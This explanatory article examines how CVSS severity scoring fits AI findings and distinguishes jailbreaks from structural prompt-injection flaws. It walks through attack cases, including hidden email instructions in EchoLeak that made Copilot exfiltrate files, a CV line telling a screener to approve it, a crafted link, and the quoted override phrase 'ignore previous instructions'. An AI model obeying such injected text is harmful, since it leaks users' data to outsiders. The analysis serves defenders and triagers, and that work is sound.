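# Rating the severity of AI vulnerabilities: guardrail bypasses and injection flaws

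## What is being rated, and how does ordinary severity scoring work?

A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's records or knocking a website offline. Companies learn of more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so their security teams rate the severity of each, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines a set of ratings into a score from 0 to 10. These teams now also receive reports about assistants built on large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to text. Some reports describe a user persuading a model to break its own rules, and others describe a stranger's email or web page taking control of what the assistant does. CVSS fits many of these reports badly because it measures damage to data and systems and has no way to score harm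 caused by the generated text itself.

### The parts of an AI assistant

A furniture shop's website assistant, for example, is built around a *model*, which the shop most likely rents from the company that trained it. The shop's developers write a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions to answer questions about orders and stay polite. Customers normally can't see it. A customer types a *message*. Software around the model then adds *retrieved documents* that look relevant, perhaps the returns policy or product reviews, and anything in the assistant's *memory*, meaning notes it saved from earlier conversations.

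The assistant may also have *tools*, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a request for them, such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. Each tool uses an *account* with its own rights. The order-lookup tool might log in to the database with an account that can read every customer's orders, even though the person typing may see only their own.

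The software joins the system prompt, message, documents and memory into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model predicts which token comes next. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are more text in the same sequence, and the training makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt without guaranteeing that it will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He argues that once a model can call tools, developers should plan for whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to them.

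### Jailbreaks, off-topic output and prompt injection

A *guardrail* is any measure for stopping a model from producing forbidden content, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. A *guardrail bypass*, or *jailbreak*, is a way for the user to get content the guardrail should block. For example, a pupil jailbreaks a homework assistant that refuses to swear by coaxing a swear word out of it. *Off-topic output* is even milder, as when a furniture shop's assistant writes a customer a soup recipe and nothing further happens.

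*Prompt injection* is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its author has no authority to give the model instructions. It is direct when the author is the user, as when a customer tells a shop's assistant that he is the manager and it applies the staff discount. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* attributes such attacks to the model's inability to tell the developer's prompt from the user's input. Injection is indirect when the text is in material the model reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate does this without using the system directly.

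A jailbreak and a direct injection can look alike because the user types both. They differ in whether the text gains any authority beyond the user's own.

### Names, types and scores

Conventional security work records a flaw's name, type and severity separately. A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier names one flaw in one product, so that the vendor, the press and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the kinds of mistake that produce flaws. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which an outsider's input becomes part of a database command. The GCVE database lists 29,779 vulnerabilities under that entry's full title, *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')*. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is used to rate severity.

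A flaw must affect confidentiality, integrity or availability to get a CVE. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, notes in *Vulnerability Metrics* that this requirement is part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. CVSS measures harm in the same three terms.

### The base metrics of CVSS v4.0

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) is the current version of the standard maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams. It defines eleven base metrics, which cover the properties of a flaw that stay the same wherever the product runs. Five of them describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw.

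- **Attack Vector (AV)** is how close the attacker must get: across a network, on an adjacent one such as Bluetooth, through local access to the machine, or by physically touching it.
- **Attack Complexity (AC)** is High if the attacker must defeat a built-in defence or first obtain a secret specific to the target, and otherwise Low. The number of attempts does not count here.
- **Attack Requirements (AT)** covers conditions that nobody installed as a defence but that still have to hold, such as winning a race between two processes. The values are None and Present.
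- **Privileges Required (PR)** is the level of access the attacker needs beforehand: None, Low (an ordinary user's) or High (an administrator's).
- **User Interaction (UI)** is what somebody other than the attacker must do. Passive means something involuntary, like viewing a page that the attacker has altered; Active means a deliberate step, like dismissing a security warning.

The other six metrics rate impact as High, Low or None. *Confidentiality* concerns who can see information, and *integrity* concerns whether it remains trustworthy and unaltered. *Availability* concerns the service itself, not its data. If an attacker deletes all the files behind a website but the server keeps responding, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) counts the loss under integrity alone. A loss can be rated High without being total, as when an attacker steals a single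 administrator's password. The assessor counts only what the attack adds, so if an attacker who could already read the data gains the ability to change it, the assessor counts only the impact on integrity.

Assessors rate these three impacts twice, once for the *vulnerable system*, which contains the flaw, and once for any *subsequent system* that the flaw harms. They separate systems by function and security policy, so the boundaries may not match the boxes on a network diagram. For example, a database that serves only a smart speaker is part of the same system as the speaker. A flaw in a virtual machine that lets an attacker delete files on the host computer affects a subsequent system, as does a flaw in a web application that causes harm in visitors' browsers.

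### An SQL injection, scored

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever the user typed, a user who types a fragment of SQL can change what the query does. A *parameterised query* prevents this by sending the user's value to the database separately, so that the database cannot interpret it as a command.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from an organisation's software to various AI models and manages the credentials for them. Its check on callers' access keys made this mistake. According to the official CVE record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), anyone who could reach the gateway could send a crafted key and read the gateway's database, and might be able to modify it. LiteLLM is an AI product, but the flaw is an ordinary one because the database, not a model, misinterprets the attacker's text. GitHub, which issued the identifier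 CVE-2026-42208, published these ratings without reasons, but the description provides most of them.

| Metric | Rating | Ground in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The attacker sends an ordinary web request |
| Attack Complexity | Low | No defence to defeat |
| Attack Requirements | None | Any route for calling a model will do |
| Privileges Required | None | No valid key or account needed |
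| User Interaction | None | Nobody else has to act |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | The database is readable, and stored credentials are at risk |
| Integrity, vulnerable system | High | The attacker "may be able to modify" the data |
| Availability, vulnerable system | High | No interruption of service mentioned |
| All three, subsequent system | None | No effect on another system described |

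Every score should come with a *vector*, a single string that lists these ratings in compact form, with slashes between the parts. LiteLLM's vector starts with a label for the CVSS version, followed by the exploitability ratings (`AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`), the impacts on the vulnerable system (`VC:H/VI:H/VA:H`), and the impacts on the subsequent system (`SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`).

CVSS scores are based on expert opinion about how severe different vectors are. With its optional metrics included, CVSS allows about 15 million vectors. FIRST's working group sorted them into 270 sets of comparable severity, had experts compare the sets, and ranked the results with Elo, the algorithm used to rank chess players. Five members of a group of more than thirty then marked where in the ranking Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the group averaged their answers. Because the scores reflect a ranking,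 a flaw scored 9.0 is rated more severe than one scored 4.5, but not necessarily twice as severe.

FIRST calls each set a *MacroVector* and gives it a score in a lookup table, which its online calculator consults. A vector that falls short of the worst case in its set loses a little:

$$\text{score} = M - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\,\frac{d_i}{D_i}$$

Here *M* is the MacroVector's score, and the sum runs over the *n* groups of metrics that are not already at their least severe level. For each group, Δ is the drop in score to the next MacroVector down, *d* is the number of steps between the vector and the worst case, and *D* is the largest number of steps possible within the set.

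For LiteLLM, the deduction is zero. All five exploitability ratings and all three ratings for the vulnerable system are at their worst, so every *d* in the sum is zero. The subsequent-system ratings are at the lowest level, with no MacroVector below them, so they are left out of the sum. The final score is therefore the table's figure of 9.3, which is in the Critical band (9.0 to 10.0). High starts at 7.0, Medium at 4.0 and Low at 0.1.

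Even this textbook case involved some judgement. The description gives no visible support for the High availability rating, but a lower one would barely change the score, because the High ratings for confidentiality and integrity are enough to keep the flaw in its MacroVector. The subsequent-system ratings matter more. FIRST advises that an SQL injection in a web application does not usually reach a subsequent system, because the application and database normally share credentials and so form one security zone. But LiteLLM's database also holds credentials for services run by other companies, and an assessor who counted those services as affected would have moved the flaw into a more severe MacroVector. FIRST's instruction to stop at an outcome that the assessor is confident an attacker can achieve supports GitHub's choice of not counting them.

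The type of flaw doesn't determine the score either. FIRST's user guide also rates an SQL injection in the database product MySQL, CVE-2013-0375, at 5.1 (Medium). The attacker needs an account first, and the losses of confidentiality and integrity are only Low.

### Severity is not risk

The result is a measure of *severity*, which means how bad the consequences of a flaw are and how easily someone can cause them, in a reasonable worst case. *Risk* also includes how likely an attack is and what a particular organisation stands to lose. NIST states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

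CVSS has optional metrics that narrow the gap. The vendor normally supplies the base ratings, and each organisation that uses the product can then add *environmental* metrics for its own set-up and a *threat* metric for the state of known attacks. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives an example with the same vector as LiteLLM's. The score starts at 9.3, falls to 8.7 if a firewall blocks access from the internet, and falls to 7.7 if an intrusion prevention system also blocks the attack. CVSS does not cover other parts of risk, such as the number of customers affected or the money at stake.

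The threat metric can lower a score when there is evidence that nobody has attacked the flaw, but it can never raise one. An organisation that leaves the metric blank gets a score that assumes attacks are already happening, although by FIRST's estimate only three to five per cent of CVEs have known exploits. Attackers did exploit LiteLLM's flaw, but its score stayed at 9.3 because it already assumed attacks. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA signalled the urgency instead, by adding the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May 2026, the day the CVE record appeared, and setting 11 May as the deadline for action.

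In practice, people still rely on the base score. They use it mainly to decide which flaws to fix first, though NIST describes it as one factor among others in that decision. It also affects what outsiders earn for reporting flaws, because bug bounty programmes commonly set rewards by severity. LiteLLM learned of its flaw through such a programme, according to *Security Update* by Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company. It fixed the flaw and then published an advisory. The score also appears at the top of public warnings. *CVE-2026-10731* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, about an SQL injection in a login page, puts the word "Critical" above the description of what the flaw does.

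Often only one organisation has checked a CVE's severity score. Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to add its own score to every CVE, even if the submitter had already supplied one. After submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely do this. Its page for the LiteLLM flaw shows GitHub's score of 9.3 and lists NIST's own assessment as "N/A".

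## Where does CVSS fail on AI findings, and where does it still work?

Because CVSS measures damage to data and systems, it still works on some AI findings. Scoring three invented reports shows where it stops working.

### Three findings, metric by metric

A visitor to the furniture shop's website types a message that gets the assistant to look up and show another customer's order. The lookup tool's account can read every order, and no code checks whether the order belongs to the visitor. In a second case, a customer gets the same assistant to write a rude poem about sofas. In a third, a user of a general-purpose model gets past its refusals and receives expert help breaking into company networks.

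| Metric | Order leak | Rude poem | Cyberattack bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | High |
| Attack Requirements | None | None | None |
| Privileges Required | None | None | None |
| User Interaction | None | None | None |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | Low | None | None |
| Integrity, vulnerable system | None | None | None |
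| Availability, vulnerable system | None | None | None |
| All three, subsequent system | None | None | None |
| **Score** | **6.9 (Medium)** | **0.0** | **0.0** |

An assessor would give the order leak the same ratings as a badly written web form that showed the wrong customer's order. The main decision is how to rate confidentiality, which is Low if the visitor gets one order and High if he can work through the order numbers and collect the whole customer list. A High rating raises the score to 8.7.

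The bypass gets High for Attack Complexity because the user has to defeat the developer's defences (refusal training and filters). This rating doesn't affect the score, since CVSS gives 0.0 to anything with six impact ratings of None.

A score of 0.0 is fair for the poem. The shop may be embarrassed, but FIRST's specification excludes damage to reputation from CVSS. The same score doesn't reflect how serious the bypass is, because the company that runs the model has lost no data and its service is still up, while the harm falls on whoever the user attacks next.

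An assessor who wants a higher score for the bypass has to stretch a definition. Rating the integrity impact High gives a score of 8.2. FIRST's wording for that rating includes "a complete loss of protection", and a model that has stopped refusing has arguably lost its protection. But FIRST defines a loss of integrity as unauthorised modification of the system's data, and the bypass doesn't change the model, its system prompt or its stored data. The assessor could also count the eventual victim's network as a subsequent system, but this conflicts with FIRST's instruction to score only the direct consequences of an exploit and to stop at an outcome the attacker can confidently achieve. After the bypass, the user still has to find a vulnerable target and carry out the attack.

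### Where the misfit comes from

The bypass scores zero because it harms third parties rather than any system the assessor can count. CVSS can score the order leak, but it has other shortcomings that affect both findings.

One problem is that a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can work on one attempt and fail on the next. FIRST describes a Low-complexity attack as one with "repeatable success", but the metric leaves out the number of attempts. The closest option is to set Attack Requirements to Present, as for a race condition. For the order leak, that lowers the score from 6.9 to 6.3. The drop is the same whether the message works nine times in ten or once in a thousand, and the success rate may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying.

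Severity also depends on what the developers have connected to the model. If the shop's assistant had no tools or customer data, the visitor's message would reveal nothing and score 0.0. If the assistant could change delivery addresses as well as read orders, the same kind of message might cause a loss of integrity. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025), a systematic review of attacks and defences, accordingly analyses threats by type of use, such as chatbot or agent, and by design choices, such as which resources the system can reach and where its input comes from.

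A CVSS score assumes a reasonable worst case, which is fairly easy to judge for a gateway like LiteLLM because it does much the same job everywhere. It is much harder for a company that trains a model to judge, because customers may connect the model to very different systems, such as a payroll system, or to none at all.

CVSS also can't settle what counts as one flaw, because an assessor has to identify the flaw before scoring it. SQL injection can be worded in endless ways too, but they all reach the database through a particular line of code, and a parameterised query there stops them all. A model has no equivalent line, so if the shop blocks the visitor's message and a paraphrase gets through, the paraphrase could be a new flaw or the old one unfixed.

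A provider can also retrain a hosted model, or adjust the filters around it, without changing its name or version number. If an attack that worked in March fails in April, an outsider can't easily tell whether the provider has removed the weakness or only made that wording less effective. The March score stays on record with no version attached.

Finally, there may be no patch. David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and the remedy is often to remove a tool or narrow its account's rights. CVSS has a metric for this, Vulnerability Response Effort, and its High value covers faults that nobody can repair without replacing the equipment. But it is a *supplemental* metric, which adds information without changing the score.

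### Why the Safety metric doesn't cover harmful content

CVSS v4.0 has a Safety value, but its purpose is too narrow to cover a model that explains how to make a weapon. *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, an article from the security testing company Synack, describes the Safety metrics as an addition for connected devices and industrial equipment, and cites an attack on a US water utility.

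The base score doesn't include safety. A vendor can report it as a supplemental metric, which doesn't affect the score. In the environmental metrics, an organisation that uses the product can rate harm to a subsequent system's integrity or availability as Safety, which ranks above High.

For the environmental version, FIRST requires that the attack damage the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, and that this damage predictably put someone at risk of injury. The injury must be at least "marginal" under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which here means major injuries to one or more people. *Safety*, by CERT/CC, the US vulnerability coordination centre that maintains the SSVC decision tree, gives the same threshold for the supplemental version.

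An injected message that made an AI agent raise the dose on a hospital's infusion pump could meet these conditions, because the attacker would have altered the agent's commands and the injury would be predictable. A bypass that produces instructions for a weapon fails the first condition, because it leaves the system's data unaltered and the service running. Any injury also depends on what the reader later decides to do. Harassment and fraud would not qualify even if an assessor waived the first condition, because the threshold is physical injury.

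CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* defines safety more broadly, in an SSVC table with separate lines for environmental, financial and psychological harm. But the entries still assume that software supports something which then breaks. At the most severe level, the financial entry covers the collapse of social systems such as elections, and the psychological entry is "N/A".

### Fifty-six attacks, four scoring systems

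*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how poorly CVSS fits AI findings. It covers 56 published attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types. Two types are jailbreaks, divided by whether the attacker can inspect the model's internals. The others are prompt injection, evasion (altering an input so that a model misreads it), extracting data from a model, inferring what was in its training data, and poisoning.

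They scored every attack with CVSS 3.1, the version before the current one, and with three other systems. Microsoft's DREAD averages five ratings, each out of ten. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact, including damage to finances and reputation. SSVC gives a decision on how urgently to act, from "defer" to "immediate".

The raters were three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2-90B and Perplexity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan questioned the models about answers that looked mistaken, then averaged the models' answers. They then measured how much each factor varied across attacks, reasoning that a factor with nearly the same value for every attack can't help rank them.

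Many factors hardly varied across the 56 attacks. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of them, and 53 had a known proof of concept under SSVC. All sixteen extraction and inference attacks received one of two CVSS vectors, which differed only in Attack Complexity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, and suggested that a better one should account for success rates and harms such as misinformation.

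The uniform metric values are weak evidence that CVSS ranks these attacks badly. Attacks on online models do arrive over a network, so a metric that records this is accurate even if it is unhelpful. Showing that the ranking is bad would require an independent ranking for comparison, and no human experts rated these attacks. The published overall scores also varied, from 5.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical).

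Some of the scores are wrong. One vector appears four times among the jailbreaks that need access to a model's internals, scored 7.5 three times and 7.1 once. The standard formula gives 7.5. Another jailbreak has a published score of 5.4, but the formula gives 3.7 for its vector. Correcting that score would extend the range further, into the Low band.

A more serious problem is how the raters dealt with jailbreaks. GPT-4o first rated the jailbreaks in the first group as having no integrity impact. After Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked it a leading question, it changed its rating, and all eight ended up with a High integrity impact. This is the same disputed reading that raises the cyberattack bypass from 0.0 to 8.2, so it accounts for much of these jailbreaks' scores.

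The raters were also inconsistent in scoring PAIR, a technique in which one model writes and refines jailbreaks for another. Under CVSS, they rated its impact Low on confidentiality and High on integrity. Under the OWASP system, they reversed this, giving it 8 out of 10 for confidentiality and 1 out of 10 for integrity. Either the raters were unreliable or "confidentiality" and "integrity" don't describe a jailbreak well enough to rate one, and we can't tell which from the study.

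Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine CVEs from 2014 to 2019 that already had official scores. The models reproduced the official CVSS vector exactly for seven of them, but the official SSVC ratings for only one. Because the CVEs are old, the official scores may have been in the models' training data.

Averaging three models' scores is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models score more than 31,000 CVEs. The models tended to misjudge the same CVEs, and combining the models improved results only marginally. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) documents misjudged severity among eight models that read bug bounty reports.

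The 56-attack study is out of date because it used 2024 models and an old version of CVSS. Nobody appears to have repeated it with expert raters or with CVSS v4.0. The closest later work is *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which applied CVSS 3.1 to a healthcare system built on a language model. As in the earlier study, different kinds of attack received similar exploitability ratings. The paper also identifies attacks that version 3.1 cannot directly express, such as flooding a model with prompts to run up its owner's bill, or trapping an agent in a loop of tool calls. It concludes that v4.0 suits such systems better, partly because v4.0 has a separate metric for attack requirements.

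### CVSS beside a rating made for agents

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, compared CVSS v4.0 with a scale of their own. They examined *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to give an AI agent new abilities. Their Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) combines five ratings from 0 to 3:

$$\text{SARS} = \frac{2\,\text{IFR} + 1.5\,\text{DG} + 1.5\,\text{AI} + 2\,\text{BR} + 2\,\text{CA}}{2.7}$$

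IFR is how easily outside text can redirect the skill, DG is how sensitive its data is, and AI here is how hard its actions are to undo. BR is how far the harm spreads, and CA is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when an agent combines it with others. Dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10.

Hossain and colleagues published the average CVSS score and the average of each SARS rating for every category of problem in a test set of 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. The SARS score is a weighted sum of these ratings, so putting the average ratings into the formula gives the average SARS score.

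| Category | Average CVSS v4.0 | Average SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.65 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.34 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.20 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.67 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.19 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.09 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.11 |
| No issue | 0.00 | 1.67 |

Hossain and colleagues emphasise the data exposure and supply chain categories, where CVSS gives a Low score to skills that their judging model classed as suspicious. They attribute this to dangers in a skill's written instructions, for which CVSS has no metric. The table supports a more modest reading, because the two scales put the categories in almost the same order. Only the last two problem categories swap places, by a tiny margin. CVSS spreads the problem categories further apart, while SARS puts all seven in its Medium band, so much of the disagreement is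 about where the scores fall on the scale.

CVSS sometimes gives the higher score. Hossain and colleagues run a public leaderboard, which had 1,299 evaluations in May 2026. It showed 164 skills rated High or Critical under CVSS and 48 under SARS. A skill called windows-control, which lets an agent operate a Windows desktop, scored 10.0 on CVSS and 8.0 on SARS. Technical impact alone can put a skill in the top CVSS band, while a high SARS score requires several of its ratings to be high.

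These figures are weaker evidence about CVSS than they seem, because a language model chose the ratings on both scales. Its instructions fixed Attack Vector at Network and Attack Complexity at Low for every skill, so two of the five exploitability metrics could not vary. The model read each skill's files without running them, yet it recorded windows-control as already under attack, which reading the files can't establish. Average CVSS scores on the leaderboard also depended heavily on the model used, ranging from 0.52 with one to 3.35 with another, although the models did not all evaluate the same number of skills.

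CVSS also fits malicious skills poorly, because it rates flaws that an attacker exploits in somebody else's product, whereas a malicious skill is closer to malware that the attacker wrote. Before scoring one, an assessor has to decide whether the "vulnerable system" is the skill, the agent or the user's computer.

### Are these just the old faults of CVSS?

A defender of CVSS could reply that security teams have dealt with most of these problems for years. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*, written for the system's twentieth anniversary, says that people still misuse its scoring rules and argue about the system. Exploits of race conditions depended on chance long before attacks on language models did. Providers have always changed web services without telling users, and some hardware flaws have never had a patch.

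Deciding where a system ends was also difficult before AI. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum discussion about the wiki software XWiki, a contributor asks whether an attack that reaches the host server has left the vulnerable system. Some XWiki users already have the right to run any code on that server, so the attack arguably crosses no boundary for them, though it might for everyone else. An assessor faces the same question with an AI assistant whose tools have more rights than the user.

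FIRST's environmental metrics, which let organisations adjust a score, can solve part of the problem. If the furniture shop changes its lookup tool to return only the logged-in customer's orders, it can override the confidentiality rating with None, and the order leak's score drops to 0.0. If a pharmacy uses the same software and its orders reveal customers' illnesses, it can override Low with High and get 8.7. These adjustments account well for differences in tools and data, provided that organisations make them instead of relying on the base score.

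The reply is weaker on chance and wording. A race condition is usually a defect in particular code, which a developer can find and remove. A language model normally produces variable output and responds to wordings that nobody has tried before. A finer scale for Attack Requirements could help CVSS express the odds of an attack succeeding, but an assessor could not use a new metric to decide whether two paraphrases are one flaw or two.

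The reply fails for harmful content because the environmental metrics offer the same kinds of impact as the base metrics, with Safety as the only addition. To raise the cyberattack bypass above 0.0, an organisation has to claim a loss that didn't happen. The threat metric can't help because it never raises a score. Conventional flaws also cause harm that CVSS leaves out, such as fines and lost customers, but that harm normally follows from a loss of data or service, which CVSS does count. The bypass causes no such loss, so all of its harm is outside the score.

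The FIRST user guide includes an Extensions Framework for adding metrics to CVSS. OWASP's AIVSS takes a similar approach by building a score for AI agents on top of CVSS.

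## What separates a guardrail bypass from a structural injection flaw?

Extra metrics don't help an assessor decide what kind of finding a report describes. The order leak and the cyberattack bypass both begin with a user typing a message into a chat box. The shop's developers can stop the leak by changing how the lookup tool reads the database. The bypass is a failure of the model's training and filters, so changing a database wouldn't affect it.

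### Two definitions

In a *guardrail bypass*, the user writes the text and gains only what the model generates in reply. The bypass doesn't let them read or change anything they couldn't before.

A *structural injection flaw* is a weakness in how a system is built. It lets less trusted text use the authority of a more trusted party, however the text is worded. A system has this flaw only if text from some person reaches the model, the model's output triggers an action or disclosure that this person has no right to, and no code outside the model checks that right. The text has then crossed a *trust boundary*, a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights, and only the model's judgement could have stopped it.

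EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, meets all three conditions. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send the employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot read the email in the background, followed the instructions, collected sensitive data from internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The outsider was allowed to email the employee but not to read the company's files, and got the data through the employee's access.

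### Four tests

The user writes the text that takes effect in a guardrail bypass, whereas an outsider wrote it in EchoLeak, an injection flaw. Text in a user's session may still come from someone else, because a web link can carry a prompt. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw, patched by Microsoft in August 2026, in which a crafted link made Copilot automatically run an attacker's prompt in the user's own session and send out the user's data.

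*Whose authority did the system use?* The assessor compares the rights the action needed with the rights of the text's author. In the order leak, the lookup tool's account has much wider rights than the visitor. This suggests a structural flaw, even though the visitor wrote the message, which on its own would suggest a bypass. The visitor may not have needed a trick, since the flaw is the same if the assistant reveals a stranger's order in response to a polite request.

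A guardrail bypass differs from a structural injection flaw in who is harmed and whether text crosses a trust boundary. NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2) that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's main user. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). An assessor has to check for a crossed boundary as well as a victim, because a bypass can help a user harm strangers later without crossing any boundary inside the system.

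The two kinds can be separated by asking whether a change elsewhere in the system would still prevent the harm if the model followed every word of the attacker's text. NIST suggests designing systems on much the same assumption, that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. For the order leak, the shop can limit the database query to the logged-in customer. For the cyberattack bypass there is no such change, because the harmful help is the output itself. The developer can filter that output, but a filter also depends on wording. This test is stricter than asking whether the flaw survives rewording, so that only a change of design removes it. Jailbreaks survive rewording too, and Brown and Jaycox write that any particular model may have infinitely many.

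The tests can give different results, as they do for the order leak. When that happens, the authority test should take priority because it determines what the attacker gained. Authorship is easier to establish and makes a good first check. The rewording test mainly shows who can fix the problem.

### Why the model's behaviour can't settle it

The same output can come from a guardrail bypass or an injection flaw, depending on who asked for it. Suppose a triager, the person who sorts incoming reports, receives a screenshot of a mail assistant's summary of the user's morning messages, which ends with a rude limerick about the user's boss. If the user asked for the limerick earlier in the conversation, this is a bypass at most. If one of the messages contained a hidden request for it, this is an injection flaw. A stranger can steer the assistant, and the next message might tell it to forward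 the mailbox.

A screenshot of the shop's assistant printing a name and address is just as ambiguous, because the details might be the user's own, another customer's, or invented by the model. An attack can also succeed with nothing unusual on the screen, as EchoLeak did.

To tell these cases apart, the triager needs the full text the model received, with the source of each part, and a log of the tool calls showing which account each one used. A recording of the chat window contains neither. Brown and Jaycox say that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording sometimes isn't enough for Google's staff to reproduce a finding.

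### Injection and jailbreaking as separate terms

The developer Simon Willison coined the term *prompt injection* in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he says he named it after SQL injection and used it to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. By March 2024 people were also using the term for jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) objected in a post. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the two definitions: jailbreaking subverts the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's prompt. Without that joining, there is no prompt injection. The post persuaded some specialists only gradually. Sander Schulhoff of Learn Prompting, a teaching site, later described giving up an earlier view of the terms after an online exchange that included Willison.

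Willison's distinction is close to the one between a bypass and a structural flaw, but it separates attacks by technique. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reprints a talk from May 2023 in which the standard example is a translation app whose user tells it to write like a pirate instead of translating into French. This counts as prompt injection because the app has joined the user's text to the developer's prompt. But the user gains only some pirate talk, and Willison calls the problem amusing. A triager who treated every prompt injection as a security flaw would have to accept a report of this one.

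### The confused deputy

The *confused deputy*, an older idea in computer security, supplies what the pirate example lacks. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save debugging output, and one user entered the name of a billing file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

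A language model connected to tools can be a confused deputy. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks this is a better comparison for prompt injection than SQL injection is. In his view, developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".

He worries that the SQL comparison leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. They might settle for a filter that blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can rephrase. Since models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, developers have to restrict what the model's output can do.

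David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A system that followed the rule strictly would have no structural injection flaws, although its model would be as easy to jailbreak as before. The rule can also make a system less useful. A mail assistant reading a stranger's message would lose access to the user's private files, which it might need to draft a good reply.

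### How NIST and OWASP classify the two

NIST sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls. Three of the goals are disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy, which correspond to the impacts in CVSS. The fourth is *misuse enablement*, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. A jailbreak is an attack by the system's main user, usually to enable misuse. An indirect injection comes from a third party who controls something the model reads, and NIST lists the other three goals as its possible goals. Misuse has no corresponding impact in CVSS, which fits the cyberattack bypass's CVSS score of 0.0.

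The taxonomy doesn't divide attacks strictly by whether the attacker is a user or an outsider. NIST notes that a user can also manipulate an agent's tools, or extract private information that the model received but the user has no right to see. These attacks affect integrity and privacy. An outsider can also use jailbreaking techniques in an indirect injection.

Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition introduces a broader category, the *direct prompting attack*, and defines a jailbreak as one kind of it. It still follows the older usage in places. For example, a passage on "direct prompt injection" recommends removing dangerous material from training data, which is a defence against misuse.

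OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, still combined the two in its 2025 ranking of risks, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes jailbreaking as a technique within prompt injection. The grouping makes sense for a list meant to raise awareness, because both attacks give a model text that overrides its instructions.

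Putting both kinds of flaw in one category hides the information a triager needs to route a report. The homework assistant that swears and the EchoLeak email both belong in the category, but the first should go to whoever trains or filters the model, and the second to whoever gave Copilot access to the files. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* blames this sort of confusion for several breaches in 2025. Promptfoo sells AI testing tools, and the claim is hard to assess without knowing how the affected companies had classified their flaws.

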